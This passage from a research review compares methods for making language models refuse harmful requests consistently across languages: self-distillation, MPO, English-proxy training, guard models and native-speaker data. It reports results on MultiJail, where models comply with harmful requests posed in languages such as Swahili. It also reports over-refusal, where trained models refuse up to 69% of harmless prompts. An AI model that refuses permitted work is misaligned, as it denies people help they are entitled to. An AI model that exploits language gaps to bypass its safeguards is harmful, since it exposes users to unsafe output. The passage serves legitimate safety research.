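4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher never changes.

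(In a second version, the teacher generates the answer instead, with similar results.) After training, the student answers without the English request or the instruction.

The tokens in an answer don't all matter equally. A word that begins a refusal matters more than a comma, so the method gives token t the weight

wₜ = cₜ × (1 − pₜ)

where cₜ measures how confident the teacher is about the next token, from 0 to 1, and pₜ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's favourite. Suppose the teacher is 0.9 confident about a word of refusal. If the student gives that word a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student already gives it 0.9, the weight is only 0.09. Most of the benefit comes from the teacher's extra information, though. With equal weights for all tokens, Qwen3's average failure rate on MultiJail was 11.1%, compared with 10.0% with these weights.

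Llama 3's failure rate in Swahili fell from 69.5% to 4.1%, even though Swahili was not in the training data. The model's exam score stayed at 48.2%, and its mathematics score rose slightly. The exam score fell to 18.6% when the teacher was given a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the instruction.

Qwen3's remaining failures in Swahili come mostly from its weak grasp of the language. After self-distillation, its failure rate on MultiJail was 67.6%, of which 61.0 points were garbled or irrelevant answers and only 6.7 were unsafe ones. In one example, the original model misread a harmful Swahili request as a question about paying for a wedding, then kept repeating a phrase. After self-distillation, the model identified the harm in its English reasoning, but its Swahili answer still made no sense. More safety training is unlikely to fix that. The researchers don't break down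 the original model's 94.9% failure rate in the same way, so we can't tell how much less often the model gave unsafe answers after self-distillation.

Self-distillation needs a model that already refuses well in English, and accurate translations of the requests. If a translation changes the meaning, the teacher reasons about one request while the student answers another. Self-distillation also takes longer to run. Training Qwen3 took 3.0 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 1.1 hours for fine-tuning. But the researchers estimate that it saves $650 on safe answers from GPT-4o, or $1,200 on the pairs of safe and unsafe answers that preference methods use. When they limited each method to 30 minutes of training, self-distillation still had the lowest failure rates.

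### Other ways of using English as the reference

*MPO* also starts from a model's English behaviour, but it compares two given answers instead of having the model write one. For a request x with a safe answer and an unsafe one, the "reward gap" is

RG = (1/N_safe) log p(safe | x) − (1/N_unsafe) log p(unsafe | x)

where N is the number of tokens in each answer (refusals are usually shorter than harmful answers). In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, which means that the tokens of the safe answer were typically about 4.9 times as probable as those of the unsafe one. In Swahili the gap was 0.05, or about 1.05 times, so the model had almost no preference. Its failure rates on the same requests were 9% in English and 57% in Swahili.

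Training makes the gap in each language match the original model's English gap for the same request, by minimising

(β × RG_target − RG_English)²

where β is a scaling constant. A second term keeps the model's activations for English requests close to what they were. Leaving it out made the model slightly safer but worse at following instructions.

The table shows percentage failure rates on MultiJail for Llama 3.1 8B after training on the same 100 examples per language. DPO stands for direct preference optimization.

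| Language | Original | Fine-tuned | DPO | MPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 14.6 | 12.7 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 20.3 | 9.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 16.8 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Korean | 52.4 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Bengali | 49.5 | 31.7 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 37.8 | 39.4 | 37.1 | 10.8 |

MPO had its largest lead over fine-tuning and DPO in Swahili, where neither of them made much difference. It also did best with training examples from each of three translation models, which ranged from weak to fairly good. This makes sense because its target is the English gap, which bad translations can't corrupt. When the researchers used the Swahili gap as the target instead, the average failure rate rose from 31.9% to 44.5%.

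The model's scores on instruction following, general knowledge and mathematics hardly fell, and some rose. Those tests don't measure over-refusal.

A retest by other researchers was less favourable. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, MPO reduced Llama 3 8B's average failure rate on MultiJail to 11.8%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 8.5%. MPO worked far better in Swahili (14.9%, compared with 50.8%), but the Bengali rate rose from 14.0% to 22.2%. MPO also preserved the model's exam score, which fine-tuning severely lowered. The retest used different training examples and only four training languages, so it may not have suited MPO.

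A simpler method keeps the training requests in English. In *English as Defense Proxy*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first varied the languages of requests and answers separately. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 18.8% of requests when both the request and the answer were in a low-resource language, 13.0% when only the request was in English, and 2.9% when only the answer was in English. They conclude that the main problem is a lack of training in refusing in those languages, rather than a failure to recognise harm. That may be too strong, since a model that misunderstands a Javanese request can also give a harmless answer in English.

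They therefore take harmful requests in English, add an instruction to answer in a particular language, and pair each with a fixed refusal in that language. Only the refusal needs translating, and a native speaker could check it in a minute. The trained model blocked over 99% of MultiJail requests, although the requests it was trained on were all in English, and kept over 95% of its average score on exam questions. Exams are a poor test of whether a model refuses harmless requests, which is a real risk when every training example ends in a refusal.

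A small experiment in BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* also suggests that training in the answer language matters. Translating both the requests and the reasoning in the safety examples worked better than leaving the reasoning in English.

Some remedies need no training. *All Languages Matter* reports that adding an instruction to the prompt cut unsafe answers in Russian from 13.0% to 2.7%, the best result for any language. Instructions can also make a model less safe. When the self-distillation researchers asked Llama 3 to check its own answers for harm, failures on MultiJail fell from 69.5% to 14.3% in Swahili but rose from 10.8% to 42.5% in Thai.

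### Guard models for many languages

A developer can add a guard model without retraining the chatbot it protects. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a guard model on 13 languages to support 100. They translated MultiJail into all 100 languages, ran the translations through the language model XLM-R and averaged the activations for each language. They sorted languages with similar averages into eight groups and trained the guard on one or two languages from each, expecting what it learned to carry over to the rest of the group.

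The guard model's training data began as 30,000 English examples that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Software translated them into the other 12 languages, so about 92% of the training data is machine translated. The largest version has about 0.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Bansal and Mishra, who work for Repello AI, report that it outperforms other guards of similar size and is competitive with larger ones.

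CREST's tests outside English are machine translated too, including those in the 11 low-resource languages used to check transfer. CREST could therefore recognise translated English requests well and still miss requests that people write directly in Hausa or Pashto.

PolyGuard's data is more varied. Its 1.9 million examples in 17 languages include real chatbot conversations and machine translations that people checked. Qwen3Guard reportedly supports 119 languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the multilingual data behind both guards relies heavily on translated English safety data.

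Translating training data can make its safety labels wrong. If software translates "drugs" as "medicine", as happened in one MultiJail request, a guard model may learn that a harmless Bengali question is unsafe. Even accurate translations mostly contain the insults and threats that English speakers use.

The review's hate-speech test avoids translated test data by using sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. The table shows how well each guard ranks veiled hate above harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and how well individual native speakers tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

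| Language | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Polish | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Mandarin | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Arabic and Hindi are both among PolyGuard's 17 training languages, so training data in a language doesn't guarantee good results in it. Unfamiliar spelling may explain the Hindi result if most of the Hindi training data was in Devanagari, but it wouldn't explain the Arabic result. Translated data alone doesn't explain the Arabic result either, because PolyGuard does much better in Polish. Both guards may do better on requests to chatbots, which they were designed for.

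Another option is to translate each message into English and check it with an English guard. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. This approach needs a decent translation system. Most guards in the UbuntuGuard test did worse on translated African conversations, even with the rules left in English. A guard that flags too many messages also causes over-refusal, even if the chatbot behind it behaves well.

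### Safety data from native speakers

Native speakers can supply the slang and local references that translated examples lack. But recruiting them to write harmful requests is slow and expensive, and such projects rarely cover low-resource languages at scale, according to Neuwinger and colleagues. They give no price, but having professionals proofread XSafety's translations cost about 12 cents an item, and writing new requests would presumably cost more.

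Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, reduced the work by using existing text. They took posts in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, from local forums and Reddit, and placed them in conversational templates. GPT-4o wrote the refusals using a list of harmful Singlish terms. They used 25,000 examples, half of them harmless, to train a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages.

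They compared DPO with KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. DPO needs both a good and a bad answer to each request, but they had such pairs only for harmful requests. The table shows the results in percent.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Answers to harmful prompts rated toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.3 | 0.2 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.5 | 1.2 | 9.8 |
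| DPO | 92.7 | 69.4 | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 99.4 | 24.0 | 8.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 99.6 | 1.0 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO without harmless prompts | 99.3 | 30.6 | 8.4 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement but lowered the model's score on general tests by about 3%. The training data had to include harmless examples, because without them a model trained with KTO refused nearly a third of harmless prompts. The same over-refusal could easily happen in other languages.

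The toxicity rate fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83% rather than the 99% the paper claims. The model refused 99.6% of harmful prompts, so nearly all of the remaining "toxic" answers must have been refusals that the toxicity classifier flagged by mistake, and the real improvement may be larger than 83%.

Singlish is a favourable case because it shares much of its vocabulary with English and Singapore has busy online forums. The same approach in Khmer or Yoruba would have less text to draw on and would start with a model that is weaker in the language.

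It isn't clear how many native examples a language needs. Lim and colleagues used 25,000, but Aziz and colleagues improved refusals with 64 examples per language by repairing internal scores. Adding more translated examples brought diminishing returns for MPO and made some of the other methods worse.

Neuwinger and colleagues tried a cheaper substitute for requests written by native speakers. They had a language model list groups, institutions and events relevant to each language, and used these to fill the blanks in some of their translated requests. Native or fluent speakers rated a sample of their prompts 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit. This method adds local references, but the surrounding sentences are still translated from English.

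No published study appears to have compared a model's refusals after training on native safety examples with its refusals after training on an equal number of translated ones. The nearest result is for a guard model described by Lemofouet and colleagues. It was trained on 386,000 examples in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai, and beat models trained on translated English data in non-English tests. Its advantage could come from the amount of data or its cultural fit, so the result doesn't establish that native writing is worth the extra cost.
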